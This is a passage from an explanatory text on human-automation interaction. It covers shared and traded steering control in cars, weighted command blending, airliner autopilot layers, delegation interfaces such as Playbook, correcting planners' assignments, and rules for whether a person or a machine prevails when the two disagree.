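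Joost de Winter, who argues against shared control in the 2022 paper, finds the comparison with horse riding unhelpful because it includes no instructions for building such a system. He also points out that riding takes considerable skill and has a high rate of injury, possibly the highest of any recreational activity. The second point is partly a joke, but it raises a fair question about how much practice drivers would need, since riders spend months learning to interpret a horse and people who hire a car expect to drive it immediately.

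### Blending two commands by formula

Person and machine can also share control without touching the same wheel. Someone who moves a robot arm with a joystick sends it commands through a computer, and the computer can mix them with commands of its own. A car can do the same if it has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. The usual formula is a weighted average:

u = (1 − α)·uh + α·ua

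Here uh is the person's command, ua is the automation's and u is what the machine does. The weight α runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the automation does. If a driver steers 10 degrees left, the automation steers 2 degrees left and α is 0.25, the car steers 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 degrees left.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, treated many earlier kinds of robot assistance as cases of this blending. The robot predicts what the person is trying to do, works out how to do it itself, and then arbitrates between the person's command and its own by choosing α. They tested what users considered good arbitration and concluded that it should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, a paper on the same framework, proposes that α should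 depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction of the user's intent.

In an invented example, an operator is moving a robot arm towards one of two cups. The robot's share of the motion is α = 2p − 1, where p is the probability that she wants the likelier cup. At first her movement fits both cups equally well, so p is 0.5, α is 0 and the arm does exactly what she commands. As she moves to the left, p rises to 0.75 and the robot contributes half of the motion. When p reaches 0.95, α is 0.9, so the robot does most of the precise final approach, which is hard to do with a joystick.

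The same rule works badly if the operator wants something that isn't on the robot's list of possible targets, such as a jar behind the left-hand cup. Her movement towards the jar looks like a movement towards the cup, so α rises to 0.9 and her commands count for only a tenth of the motion. Unlike the driver at the wheel, she can't push harder once the joystick is at its limit, so her resistance helps only if it lowers the robot's confidence that she wants the cup. Dragan and Srinivasa also identify a feedback problem: the robot's help changes the behaviour it uses to predict what the user wants. If a person stops correcting the arm because correction seems useless, the robot may treat that as agreement.

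Averaging can fail even when each party's plan would have worked by itself. Suppose there is a fallen branch in the road. The driver steers 20 degrees left to avoid it, and the automation steers 20 degrees right. With α at 0.5, the average is zero and the car goes straight into the branch. With α at 0.3, the car steers 8 degrees left, which may not be enough to miss it.

A haptic wheel doesn't completely escape this problem. A driver's arms also act somewhat like a spring, pulling the wheel towards the angle she wants, θh, with a stiffness Kh. If only these two springs act on the wheel, it settles at

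θ = (K·θa + Kh·θh)/(K + Kh)

This is the blending formula again, with the machine's weight, α, equal to K/(K + Kh). If both stiffnesses are 0.1, the wheel stays at the centre and the car hits the branch. But the driver can feel the disagreement and stiffen her arms. If she raises Kh to 0.9, the machine's weight falls from a half to a tenth, and the wheel turns 16 degrees left. So on a haptic wheel the driver can change α herself, in a way she already knows, if she has time and the motor isn't too strong for her.

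Designers of blended systems have looked for other ways around the problem. Wang and colleagues describe models that combine the two commands as a joint probability distribution instead of adding them. In principle, such a model can represent left and right as two good options with a bad one between them. Another approach is a filter that changes the person's command only when it is unsafe. Northwestern University's *Shared Control* describes a project that lets users influence how control is arbitrated. In an exploratory study, people with and without spinal cord injuries told the researchers how they wanted the sharing adjusted. Letting users adjust the degree of sharing makes sense when they use the same assistive device every day.

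### Failures without warning in a Delft simulator

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared shared and traded control when the automation fails without warning. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. Each wore a virtual reality headset and drove along a two-way country road at a fixed 50 km/h, with no control over the pedals. The other traffic moved at 40 km/h, so the drivers repeatedly had to overtake and return to their lane before they met oncoming vehicles.

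After practice runs, each participant drove once by hand, then four times with shared control and four with traded control in random order. In every automated run, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist as though it had not detected him. It gave no alarm and would hit him unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told participants that the system might make such errors and that they had to step in when it behaved unsafely.

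Under shared control, the driver and the automation could both apply torque throughout. Under traded control, the automation gave up all its authority as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 N·m, roughly the weight of a small apple on the rim. Once the driver had stayed below that threshold for more than a second, the automation gradually took control back.

Drivers reacted sooner under shared control, with a large average difference of 1.33 standard deviations. They also kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist, meaning the time left before impact if both had carried on as they were. This differed by 0.35 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.03. The hardest push that drivers made on the wheel was weaker under shared control. George and colleagues do not report the number of crashes, so their results do not show how many collisions shared control prevented.

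Comparing the reaction times takes some care because the researchers had to measure them differently in the two conditions. Under shared control, the measurement ended when the driver's torque began to conflict with the automation's. Under traded control, it ended when authority passed to the driver. This difference could explain part of the gap. Time to collision doesn't have that problem, so it is probably better evidence, even though the effect is smaller.

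The researchers expected shared control to produce less conflict between the two torques, but it didn't (p = 0.42). But the more people had to fight the wheel during a run, the less they agreed that the vehicle had understood their intentions. The vehicle didn't understand their intentions at all, because it was following a path that the researchers had recorded in advance.

Participants rated shared control higher than traded control for having enough control, understanding the vehicle and working together with it. They rated their own responsibility high in both conditions, with no clear difference. In written answers, some liked being able to override the car easily and always having access to the wheel. Others disliked the abrupt changeovers in traded control, and one participant felt less responsible under shared control because the wheel had forced them into certain moves.

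Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure tended to report feeling more in control. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, and that people may notice their own influence more when they make one. If that is right, a designer who relied on satisfaction surveys could choose the wrong system.

George and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence for an evaluation method, and they don't claim a general finding about people and automation. They deliberately used simple versions of both systems, and their traded control had no warning sounds or requests to take over. Their comparisons of how much control people felt they had were exploratory and weren't corrected for the number of tests. In every critical event, the person was right and the machine was wrong. A different design might have done better if the driver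 had been about to hit a motorcyclist that the automation had detected.

### The debate over sharing and trading

For about ten years, David Abbink and Joost de Winter debated shared and traded control in front of their students at Delft, and Sebastiaan Petermeijer then tried to reconcile their views. De Winter and colleagues turned these debates into their 2022 paper. Abbink, who argues for sharing, also worked on the 2026 simulator study. In the debate, both want full automation eventually but disagree about what to do while automation is imperfect.

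Abbink blames traded control itself for many of the familiar problems of automation, such as inattention, loss of skill and excessive trust. He thinks it works in airliners because airlines select and train pilots and put two of them in the cockpit, and because the pilots usually have plenty of time. A driver has none of these advantages. He argues that if the law holds her responsible for what the car does, she should keep her hands on the wheel and feel what the automation is doing.

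In a 2008 experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, a simulated sensor failed just before a bend, and the automation stopped steering without warning. Drivers who had been sharing the wheel stayed in their lane, but every driver who had been supervising the automation went off the road.

De Winter replies that this was an unlikely combination of a complete sensor failure, the worst possible moment, and a driver who did not know the system's limits. He prefers to look at ordinary driving, where the benefits of shared control are small. On a narrow simulated road, drivers were on average 8.7 cm from the middle of their lane when steering by hand and 7.4 cm when sharing control. On a wider road, the distance fell from 23 cm to between 14 and 16 cm. Automatic lane-keeping can do better without a person, so he sees little reason to share the task to improve performance.

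The extra help may also encourage people to take more risks. In a simulator study by Melman and colleagues, drivers averaged 113.3 km/h with shared steering and 105.7 km/h without it. The designers could prevent this by reducing the guidance as the car went faster, which made speeding less comfortable. De Winter would prefer a system that limits speed directly.

Abbink and De Winter also disagree about how well drivers would manage once the guidance is gone. Abbink expects people who keep steering to keep their skill. De Winter cites research on movement learning in which physical guidance often failed to help and sometimes made learning worse. Learners may come to rely on the guiding force and do badly without it. This is a reasonable worry about novice drivers, but the studies did not examine whether experienced drivers lose skill. De Winter also suggests that shared control could damage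 skills more than traded control does, but this is as speculative as the opposite claim, and he offers no long-term driving study to support it.

Conflict is a harder problem for Abbink. If the automation starts to overtake while the driver means to stay in lane, they will push against each other. Predicting the driver's intentions can reduce such conflicts, but some predictions will be wrong. De Winter cites a survey in which drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because the forces were uncomfortable. A driver who finds the wheel annoying may switch the system off and lose its benefits.

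But traded control is annoying too. Petermeijer and colleagues compared traded and shared control on a test track, using the same control algorithm for both. The car's planned path took it uncomfortably close to a parked car. Under traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. Under shared control, they pushed the car further out against the resistance of the wheel while the automation stayed on. They preferred shared control, at least in this situation, where they wanted to change one small thing and leave the rest alone.

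De Winter's best argument concerns emergencies. Bhardwaj and colleagues had the automation swerve to avoid a pedestrian in a simulator. In some runs, they made it steer into oncoming traffic instead. De Winter used their results to estimate the number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steers correctly 99% of the time:

| Who steers | Expected collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
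| The automation alone, with the steering wheel disconnected | 10 |
| Driver and automation, with strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver and automation, with weak guidance | 228 |

The last figure is high mainly because drivers interfered with the automation. Failures account for at most 10 of the 228 collisions, so with weak guidance more than a fifth of the drivers must have crashed even when the automation was steering correctly. Raising the stiffness prevented most of these crashes, but it also made the automation harder to resist when it was wrong, and Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that drivers may be unable to override strong guidance during a fault. No choice of K removes this trade-off, because the spring pushes equally hard whether its target is right or wrong.

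Abbink doesn't think such cases belong in the debate, because automatic emergency braking acts in the last second or so, when a person could no longer respond well, and nobody relies on it while driving. De Winter accuses him of removing the examples that go against him. Abbink seems right that we can't learn much about how to divide an hour of driving from a system that acts for one second. But De Winter's figures do count against giving a person equal influence at every moment. A car could share control in ordinary driving and still leave a last-second swerve to the machine, a combination that the paper's conclusion mentions as needing more research.

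Petermeijer thinks each man has different driving conditions in mind. He favours traded control where conditions are simple and the car can give plenty of notice. For example, the Mercedes-Benz system that lets drivers read the news worked only on certain motorways at up to 60 km/h and gave ten seconds' warning. On busier roads, where nobody knows in advance how much time the driver will have to react, he thinks she should share control so that she can respond at once. In a crowded city centre, she may have to do all the driving herself.

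This is a sensible compromise, but Petermeijer acknowledges that the performance curves behind it are hypothetical. He also concedes that there is little evidence for one of Abbink's central claims, that hands on the wheel keep a driver's mind on the road. A person may hold the wheel while thinking about something else. De Winter and colleagues cite a review that found 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from automation, but they write that only a few articles have directly compared sharing control with trading it.

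### What cars do when the driver steers lightly

Many cars on sale can keep to the middle of a lane and control their speed and following distance, but the driver must still supervise them. If she turns the wheel slightly to leave more room for a lorry, some of these systems keep helping and others stop. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, calls the first behaviour cooperative steering.

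IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes how four systems responded when a driver moved gently from one side of the lane to the other:

| System | During the manoeuvre | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Lane centring stays on | Nothing to resume |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Lane centring stays on | Nothing to resume |
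| General Motors Super Cruise | Lane centring stops | Resumes, sometimes after a delay, once the driver has returned to the middle and stopped steering |
| Tesla Autopilot | Lane centring stops | The driver must switch it back on |

The General Motors design is awkward for a driver who wants to stay on one side of the lane, because she gets no steering help until she gives up that position. But if the system switches off whenever she steers, she should always know who is steering, and it won't make an adjustment she isn't expecting.

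*Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), the car rating protocol of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), makes cooperative steering one of seven rating categories. It states that lane centring should encourage the driver to share the steering and should not switch off whenever she adjusts the wheel, because doing so may discourage her from staying physically involved. It also requires cars to monitor whether the driver is watching the road, so IIHS doesn't treat shared steering as a substitute for attention.

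Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with these four systems to look for an effect on drivers (*Design intent gets lost in translation*, 2024). The owners watched videos of their own make of car on a motorway. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car passed a pickup truck and trailer that were touching the lane line, and in the third, the truck and trailer had just been weaving in and out of their lane. The researchers asked the owners what they would do in each situation with the automation on.

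When passing the steady truck, owners of the cooperative systems were 26% more likely than the other owners to say they would steer to one side, and 40% less likely to say they would keep both hands off the wheel. When the truck had been weaving, these differences were 29% and 48%. On the clear road, the two groups gave almost the same answers about their hands. Each group included one system that allowed hands-free driving on some roads and one that didn't, so that feature alone is unlikely to explain the results.

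The differences are smaller than these percentages suggest, because few people in either group wanted to keep their hands off the wheel. After the truck had been weaving, about 10% of owners with noncooperative systems said they would keep their hands off, compared with about 5% of owners with cooperative systems. The owners were also answering questions about videos. And because they had chosen their own cars, Ford and Nissan buyers may differ from Tesla and General Motors buyers in ways the researchers didn't adjust for, although they did adjust for factors such as how often owners normally drove hands-free.

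An earlier IIHS survey found a similar pattern. According to Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving*, users of Super Cruise and Autopilot were more likely than ProPILOT users to do things that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. Since Super Cruise permits hands-free driving, the steering response may explain little of this difference.

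Alexandra Mueller, who led the 2024 study, suggests that people may intervene less when they have to keep switching the system back on. This explanation, which again involves the burden of a takeover, is plausible. But most owners in every group believed that their system stayed on when they steered, so most Tesla and General Motors owners were wrong about their own cars. If having to reactivate the system did discourage them from steering, it must have done so through habit, without their being able to say what the car did. Their mistake also casts doubt on the argument that switching off makes it clear who is steering.

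Drivers may not want to share the steering much. Between 13% and 18% of each group said they preferred to be involved in it, while about two thirds or more preferred to let the system handle it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that some drivers may need a system that requires them to take part, since most current systems only allow it. However, a long, straight motorway requires little steering from either the driver or the system.

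A system that stays on can still be hard to direct. Mueller and colleagues note that some systems resist the driver's steering so strongly that drivers complain the car is "fighting" them. Some manufacturers have dealt with this by making the resistance high when the driver first turns the wheel and then letting it fall quickly as she continues. In effect, K drops once it is clear that she means to steer. The survey did not measure resistance, and the researchers say it is not yet clear how strong it should be for drivers to feel that the car is cooperating.

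## Steering by targets, limits and plans

When a driver and the automation share a springy steering wheel, the driver has to keep pushing against the automation's path unless she can change it. In supervisory control, the person changes the automation's target and the automation works out the movements, so one instruction can last for minutes or hours. But the person no longer feels what the machine is doing, so if she sets the wrong target, she has to notice the mistake on a display or in what the machine does next.

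The simplest target is a single number. The heated tank's controller is set to 80°C. If the operator wants 75°C, she enters 75, and the controller starts to close the steam valve because the liquid is now 5 degrees too warm. She doesn't need to know how far the valve should close, and the controller keeps correcting for cold mornings and scale on the coil.

A limit specifies only what the automation must avoid. The operator might allow any temperature between 74 and 78°C, which would let the controller use more steam when steam is cheap. (Safety limits that an operator can't change raise a different question, about who should prevail.)

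### The airliner's three layers

An airliner's automation stacks several controllers on top of each other. In a simplified version, the flight computer compares the aircraft's position with the programmed route and calculates that it should fly a heading of 280 degrees. The aircraft is on 270. A second controller converts the difference into a bank angle:

target bank = target heading − actual heading, up to 25 degrees

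Here the target bank is 10 degrees to the right. A third controller moves the wing surfaces until the aircraft reaches that bank. As the aircraft turns, the target bank shrinks, and the wings are level again at 280 degrees.

Each controller's output is the target for the one below it, so a pilot can step in at any point in the chain. Her input replaces the work of the controllers above that point, while those below it continue to operate.

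| Layer | The pilot supplies | The automation supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed route | The route, the runway and any limits on height or speed along the way | The headings, heights and speeds, and the movements that achieve them |
| Dialled targets | A heading, a speed and an altitude, set with knobs | The movements that reach and hold them |
| Hand flying | The movements of the controls | Little or nothing |

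The middle layer is useful when plans change late. Suppose an aircraft flying at 180 knots, or 3 nautical miles a minute, is 12 miles from landing and following a programmed route to the left-hand of two parallel runways. The air traffic controller switches it to the right-hand runway, whose centreline is 1 mile away.

To reprogram the route, a pilot must find the right page on the flight computer, select the new runway and approach, remove any gap between the old route and the new one, check the result against the chart, and have the other pilot confirm it. If this takes 90 seconds, an aircraft flying at 180 knots covers 4.5 miles while still heading for the wrong runway. If it then turns 30 degrees to the right, it moves sideways at 180 × sin 30°, or 90 knots, and takes 40 seconds to cross the 1-mile gap. It lines up with the new runway a little under 6 miles out.

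Dialling a heading 30 degrees to the right takes about 5 seconds, and the turn lines the aircraft up with the runway about 10 miles out. Airlines commonly require an approach to be stable by 1,000 feet above the runway, about 3 miles out on a normal descent. A crew that dials the heading has more than two minutes to get ready before that point, while a crew that reprograms the automation instead has less than one.

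A pilot flying by hand could start the turn just as quickly, but she would also have to hold the bank, height and speed herself, and her colleague would have to monitor her flying while he set up the new approach. With a dialled heading, the automation holds all three, so both pilots can think about the runway. One of them can reprogram the route later, once the aircraft is going the right way.

Dialling has its own risks. The aircraft holds the dialled heading until somebody changes it, so if the crew forget to set the automation to line up with the new runway, the aircraft will fly straight across the centreline. The crew also lose any height limits in the programmed route, and several layers give them more modes to confuse.

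Reprogramming a flight computer after a runway change can contribute to a fatal crash. In December 1995 the crew of American Airlines 965 were descending towards Cali, in Colombia, when the controller offered them a straight-in approach to a different runway. They accepted, which left them little time. One of the pilots entered the letter R for a radio beacon near the airport, but the flight computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards it in the dark, among mountains. The crew noticed and turned back, but the aircraft hit a mountain, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. The Colombian investigators listed several causes, including the crew's failure to fall back on basic radio navigation once the flight computer became confusing and took up too much of their attention.

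### Calling a play

A pilot changing runways has to choose between a simple layer of automation that does little and a powerful one that takes time to instruct. A delegation interface is meant to ease this choice by letting the person assign a task in as much or as little detail as she likes. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who developed the best-known version, took the idea from a sports team's playbook. The coach calls a play by name, and the players, who already know what it involves, work out the details on the field.

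Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes Playbook, a prototype for planning missions with uncrewed combat aircraft. Each play is a tree of tasks. A mission against an airfield, for example, always includes flying in, attacking and flying out, and each of these divides into smaller tasks. The operator has to supply only a target, a home base and two meeting points. In extreme cases, she can produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections. She can also open any branch and specify it herself, down to single steps that the aircraft can carry out directly.

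The same structure would suit a civilian job. Suppose a mountain rescue coordinator has four drones to look for a missing walker, and her library includes this play:

- Search an area
  - Take off
  - Fly to the area
  - Sweep the area
    - Divide it into strips
    - Fly along each strip
    - Photograph anything warm
  - Return and land

She calls the play by name and draws a rectangle of 4 by 3 kilometres on the map. The planner checks whether the drones can search it. Each drone photographs a strip 100 metres wide at 10 metres per second, so it covers 0.06 square kilometres a minute. Its battery lasts 30 minutes, and it spends 5 of those flying out and back, so it can search 1.5 square kilometres in the remaining 25. Four drones can search 6 square kilometres, which is half of the rectangle. The planner reports the shortfall instead of starting a search it can't finish. Miller requires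 any subordinate that can't carry out an instruction to report that. The coordinator can then shrink the area or accept a second flight.

Miller distinguishes five ways of delegating, which a person can combine:

| Way of delegating | What the coordinator might specify |
|---|---|
| A goal | Have photographs of the whole valley by 4 p.m. |
| A full or partial plan | Carry out "search an area", flying the strips from north to south |
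| Something to avoid | Stay out of the side valley where the helicopter is working |
| Something to include | Send one drone over the footbridge first |
| A policy, or set of priorities | Searching near water is worth more than searching open slopes |

A policy is the most abstract of these because it gives the planner a way to score outcomes instead of naming a particular one. The planner can then compare options that the coordinator never thought about. A policy suits instructions that she has to give well in advance.

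Now suppose that ten minutes into the search, a walker finds a rucksack beside a stream. The coordinator assigns two drones to the stream and lets the other two continue, which changes one branch of the play without cancelling the rest. The planner needs an up-to-date record of what the drones have done, so that it doesn't send them back over finished strips or include a take-off for a drone already in the air. Miller identifies this as one of the challenges of using plays in real time. The prototype planned missions before take-off, and it let the operator delegate only by plans and by things to include. Miller thought that adding goals and things to avoid would need fairly modest changes, and demonstrated policies in a separate system.

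Delegation also depends on what the person knows about the machine. Miller says the supervisor must understand the subordinate's limits, and either avoid tasks beyond them or give more explicit instructions. If the coordinator doesn't know that the drones' heat cameras can't see through dense trees, she will call the play for a forest and trust the empty result.

### Plays against waypoints in RoboFlag

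In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple form of Playbook in a computer game called RoboFlag. Each participant supervised a team of up to eight simulated robots that had to capture the flag of an equally large opposing team. Depending on the experiment, participants could direct the robots with automated plays, manually placed waypoints, or both.

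In the first of three experiments, the opposing team switched unpredictably between attack and defence, and participants won more often and finished sooner with the delegation interface. In the second, participants did best when they could use both plays and waypoints as they saw fit, although they reported a slightly higher workload. That increase is worth accepting if the extra control lets a person rescue a play that is going wrong.

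The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which differed in how abstract a command could be and in whether it went to one robot or several. The flexible interfaces produced better results than the restricted ones with four robots, but not with eight.

One possible reason is that more robots give a person many more commands to choose from. Suppose she can give any of three kinds of command to any group of robots. Four robots can form 15 different groups, which makes 45 possible commands, and eight can form 255, which makes 765. Nobody considers them all, but choosing takes time, and the game continues meanwhile. At any moment, it is also more likely that at least one of eight robots needs help than one of four.

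Parasuraman and colleagues also modelled the operator's work on a computer, and the model's predictions of workload closely matched the experiments. In such a model, the operator of the most flexible interface chooses a kind of command, then the robots to receive it, and then acts. The predicted workload for this interface was high, particularly with eight robots. But interfaces with only waypoints mostly produced a higher workload than those with plays, so removing the plays wouldn't have helped.

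*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the National Academies' review of research on people working with automated systems, reports that in later studies, delegating by plays reduced workload and helped even in conditions the plays weren't designed for. It also warns that people who give only broad instructions may be less aware of the situation and less likely to notice when they need to intervene. The review calls for research on how plays affect awareness, which is largely unknown.

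### Who draws the first plan

A person can direct a planner by drawing a plan, by setting limits and letting the planner find a solution, or by correcting a finished plan. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) compared these arrangements in a study of 30 pilots from eight major airlines, who had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially.

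Each pilot used one of three systems to work through the same four cases, in which weather made the original route doubtful:

- The sketching system let pilots draw a route on a map by clicking on navigation points. The computer then calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- The constraint system added a second option. Pilots could set the destination and the worst turbulence and rain they would accept, and the computer found the shortest route that fitted.
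- The automatic system had both of these tools, but it also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem, aiming for no turbulence and no rain at all.

Pilots with the automatic system therefore had the same means of control as the others. The only difference was that they started with a finished plan.

In the first case, a line of thunderstorms lay across the path of a flight from Portland to the Chicago area. One pilot using the sketching system drew one route north of the storms and one south of them. While drawing the southern route, he reasoned that the storms might move further south than forecast, so he moved it to allow for that. He compared the two routes and chose the northern one. A pilot using the constraint system decided at once to go north, asked for a route with only light turbulence and light rain, and got a northern route that he liked. Both pilots reached a sensible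 answer, but the one who drew his own routes had to think about how far he trusted the forecast.

That thought mattered in the third case, which Layton and colleagues included because they knew the computer would do badly. The computer treated forecasts as certain, so it recommended a route that was good only if the weather developed exactly as predicted. Any of the pilots could have corrected for this, since they all know that storms stray from forecasts. The case tested whether pilots who saw the computer's plan first would still use that knowledge.

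*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a companion study, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997). They found that when the computer made a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation of the problem, the person was drawn towards it, even when it was very poor.

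This is evidence against the idea that people need only the means to correct a machine's work. The pilots had the tools and could easily have drawn another line on the map. Woods and Sarter's argument starts with a person who has already noticed that something is wrong, but an early suggestion can prevent her from noticing.

An experiment by Rovira and colleagues, described in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007), supports the same conclusion. Participants in a simulated battle had to match friendly units with enemy targets. Some received only relevant facts about each possible pairing, such as distances. Others received recommendations, as a ranked list, the top three choices or a single best choice. Recommendations helped more than facts when the computer was right, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell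 sharply with all three kinds of recommendation and did not with facts alone. The fall was greater when the computer was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, presumably because participants had less reason to doubt the more reliable computer.

Giving people three options instead of one therefore didn't protect them. It might help more to delay the suggestion until the person has looked at the problem, or to ask for their limits first, as the constraint system did. But a delay wastes time when the computer is right, and a pilot with a thunderstorm ahead may prefer to have the plan right away.

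### Correcting a planner's orders

Pilots in the flight-planning study had time to think and nobody else to manage. *In-the-loop or on-the-loop*, by Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, describes a faster task, in which a planner assigned jobs to people running around a university campus in Nottingham. They were playing a game called AtomicOrchid, using phones to find and rescue virtual targets before a virtual radioactive cloud reached them. Each target needed two players with the right combination of roles, such as a soldier and a transporter. Coordinators in a headquarters could see the whole cloud, but the players could not.

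In the first version with a planner, the computer sent its assignments straight to the players. The coordinators could disagree only by sending text messages, and players carried out 5 of the coordinators' 16 instructions about tasks. The planner regularly split up pairs to shorten the total distance everyone travelled. Players disliked this, especially in the middle of a job. Of the 11 assignments they rejected, 10 would have interrupted a job already under way.

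In the second version, the coordinators chose when to request a plan, could change any assignment by dragging names and targets, and had to approve the result before players saw it. A "keep" box let them keep one assignment unchanged while the planner worked out the rest around it.

In one session, the planner proposed a new target for two players who were already on their way to another. One of them hadn't pressed "accept", so the computer listed the pair as available. The coordinator could see them moving on the map, so he ticked "keep" on their existing assignment and asked for a new plan. The new plan kept that assignment and gave tasks to the others. The exchange took 24 seconds from the first request to the approval, and the two players never knew about it. The captain with the broken de-icing truck wanted this kind of correction.

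Another correction, made at the start of a game, went badly. The coordinator called the planner's proposals "stupid" and replaced three of its four targets with those nearest the cloud, because he wanted to collect the distant ones first. Two players "died" trying to reach them, and only one of the three new assignments was completed. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the planner could simulate a coordinator's changes and show the likely outcome before he approves them. This coordinator would still have made the decision, but he would have had a reason to reconsider.

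Over the whole trial, the coordinators changed 11 of the planner's 45 assignments. The results look impressive at first:

| | Planner sends assignments directly | Coordinators edit and approve them |
|---|---|---|
| Players accepted | 24 of 51 | 30 of 39 |
| Players completed | 21 of 51 | 28 of 39 |
| Share of targets rescued | about 72% | 70% |

Players completed a much larger share of the assignments they received in the second version, but they rescued about the same share of targets. Part of the improvement comes from how assignments were counted. The second column leaves out proposals that the coordinators discarded before the players saw them, whereas in the first version every proposal went to the players. Fischer and colleagues also changed the phone app between versions, used different people, and ran only two sessions of each, so they warn that other differences may have affected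 the comparison. The trial provides stronger evidence that coordinators can correct a plan quickly and spare players some unnecessary running than that these corrections lead to more rescues.

It also produced a milder case of the problem that Layton and colleagues were looking for. The coordinators sometimes approved the planner's assignments quickly and without discussion, letting through team changes they could easily have prevented.

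### Being allowed to change a forecast

People may also reject a good algorithm altogether. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey examined this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Their participants could earn money by predicting outcomes such as students' scores on a standardized test. After learning that a statistical model was imperfect, participants chose whether to rely on its forecasts or their own.

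In the second of three studies, a little under half of the participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. About seven in ten chose it when they could adjust each forecast slightly, and about as many did so when the limit was 2 percentile points as when it was 10. The researchers concluded that people wanted some control over the forecast, but not necessarily much.

People who could modify the forecasts also got better results, because more of them used the model, which was better at the task than they were. This doesn't mean that their adjustments improved the forecasts, and an adjustment of 2 points could have made little difference either way. The finding is about whether people will use automation, and doesn't show whether they can correct it when it is wrong.

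If a small adjustment is enough to win people over, a company may be tempted to offer one that makes no practical difference. The driver who wants a following gap of 76 metres isn't helped by a dial that moves it from 46 to 48, even if she likes the car better for having one. The forecasters were also under no time pressure and had no knowledge that the model lacked, so their experience is weak evidence about how pilots or rescue coordinators would respond.

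### Whether the person or the machine shifts the work

The amount of help a person needs can change from minute to minute. In adaptable automation, the person changes how work is divided between herself and the machine, while in adaptive automation the machine does this. The rescue coordinator uses adaptable automation when she takes a drone out of the play and places its waypoints herself. An adaptive version might start sorting the photographs for her when she begins to miss things in them. The triggers designers have used for such changes include fixed times, critical events, a fall in the person's performance and physiological measurements.

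The argument for adaptive automation is that the people who most need help may be too busy to ask for it. The National Academies cite research in which operators became too busy to change the level of automation, and note that managing it can add to their work, which is another form of clumsy automation.

In an experiment with simulated uncrewed vehicles, an automated aid switched on only when a participant's accuracy at noticing changes on the display fell below a threshold. People noticed more changes, understood the situation better and had a lower workload with automation than without it. Their workload and their ability to notice changes improved more with the adaptive aid than with automation that didn't adapt. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo take such results as support for adaptive automation. But the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done as well by switching the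 aid on themselves.

The main argument against letting the machine change the division of work is that the change can surprise people. A person who makes the change herself can prepare for it, but if the machine makes it, she may find that a job she was doing is no longer hers, or that one she had handed over has come back. Charles Billings and David Woods criticized adaptive automation in 1994 for making systems less predictable. The triggers make this worse, because they are most likely to be met when she is already struggling to keep up. The machine may also misjudge her situation. For example, a coordinator who stops looking at photographs because she is talking to the walker's family might not want anything to change.

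Direct comparisons mostly favour letting the person choose rather than the machine. Gloria Calhoun reviewed them in 2021 and, according to the National Academies, concluded that adaptable automation generally produced lower workload, better performance and higher preference ratings, though she cautioned that there were few studies. The workload result is surprising, because adaptable automation gives people an extra job. Perhaps making a change takes less effort than working out what the machine has just changed, or perhaps the participants were seldom too busy to make one.

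A combination may work better than either. Miller and colleagues recommended one in 2005, with the balance depending on the person's workload and competence and on how predictable the automation is. Before the search begins, the rescue coordinator could allow the machine to sort the photographs if she hasn't opened one for two minutes, as long as it displays a notice that it is doing so. She could also forbid it to change where the drones fly. The machine would still act when she was too busy to ask, but only in ways she had agreed to when she had time to think.

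## Who prevails when person and machine disagree

The rescue coordinator can agree in advance what the machine may do without asking her, but she can't foresee every disagreement. Suppose she sends a drone further up the stream when it has just enough charge left to fly home, and it is programmed to turn back at that point. She has plenty of graded control, but the designers still need a rule for whether the drone follows her command or its program.

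If the person always prevails, an operator can keep flying a drone when its battery is low. She may lose it, or she may know that a colleague upstream has a spare battery. If the machine prevails once a stated limit is reached, she can send the drone anywhere until its charge falls to 20%, and then it comes home whatever she does. Designers can also make the rule depend on time. She would then control the drone until two seconds before a collision with a rescue helicopter, when it would swerve by itself because she couldn't react soon enough.

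Limits can be hard or soft. An operator can't override a hard limit. A soft limit resists or warns her, but she can still override it, for example by confirming her command so that the drone flies on.

### When there is no time to ask

Human factors guidance has traditionally favored the person's authority over the machine's. A 2003 design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires automated systems to keep the user in command, because the user is responsible for the task and automation can fail. It also advises against automation that can veto a user's actions and can't be overridden, unless the user has too little time to decide.

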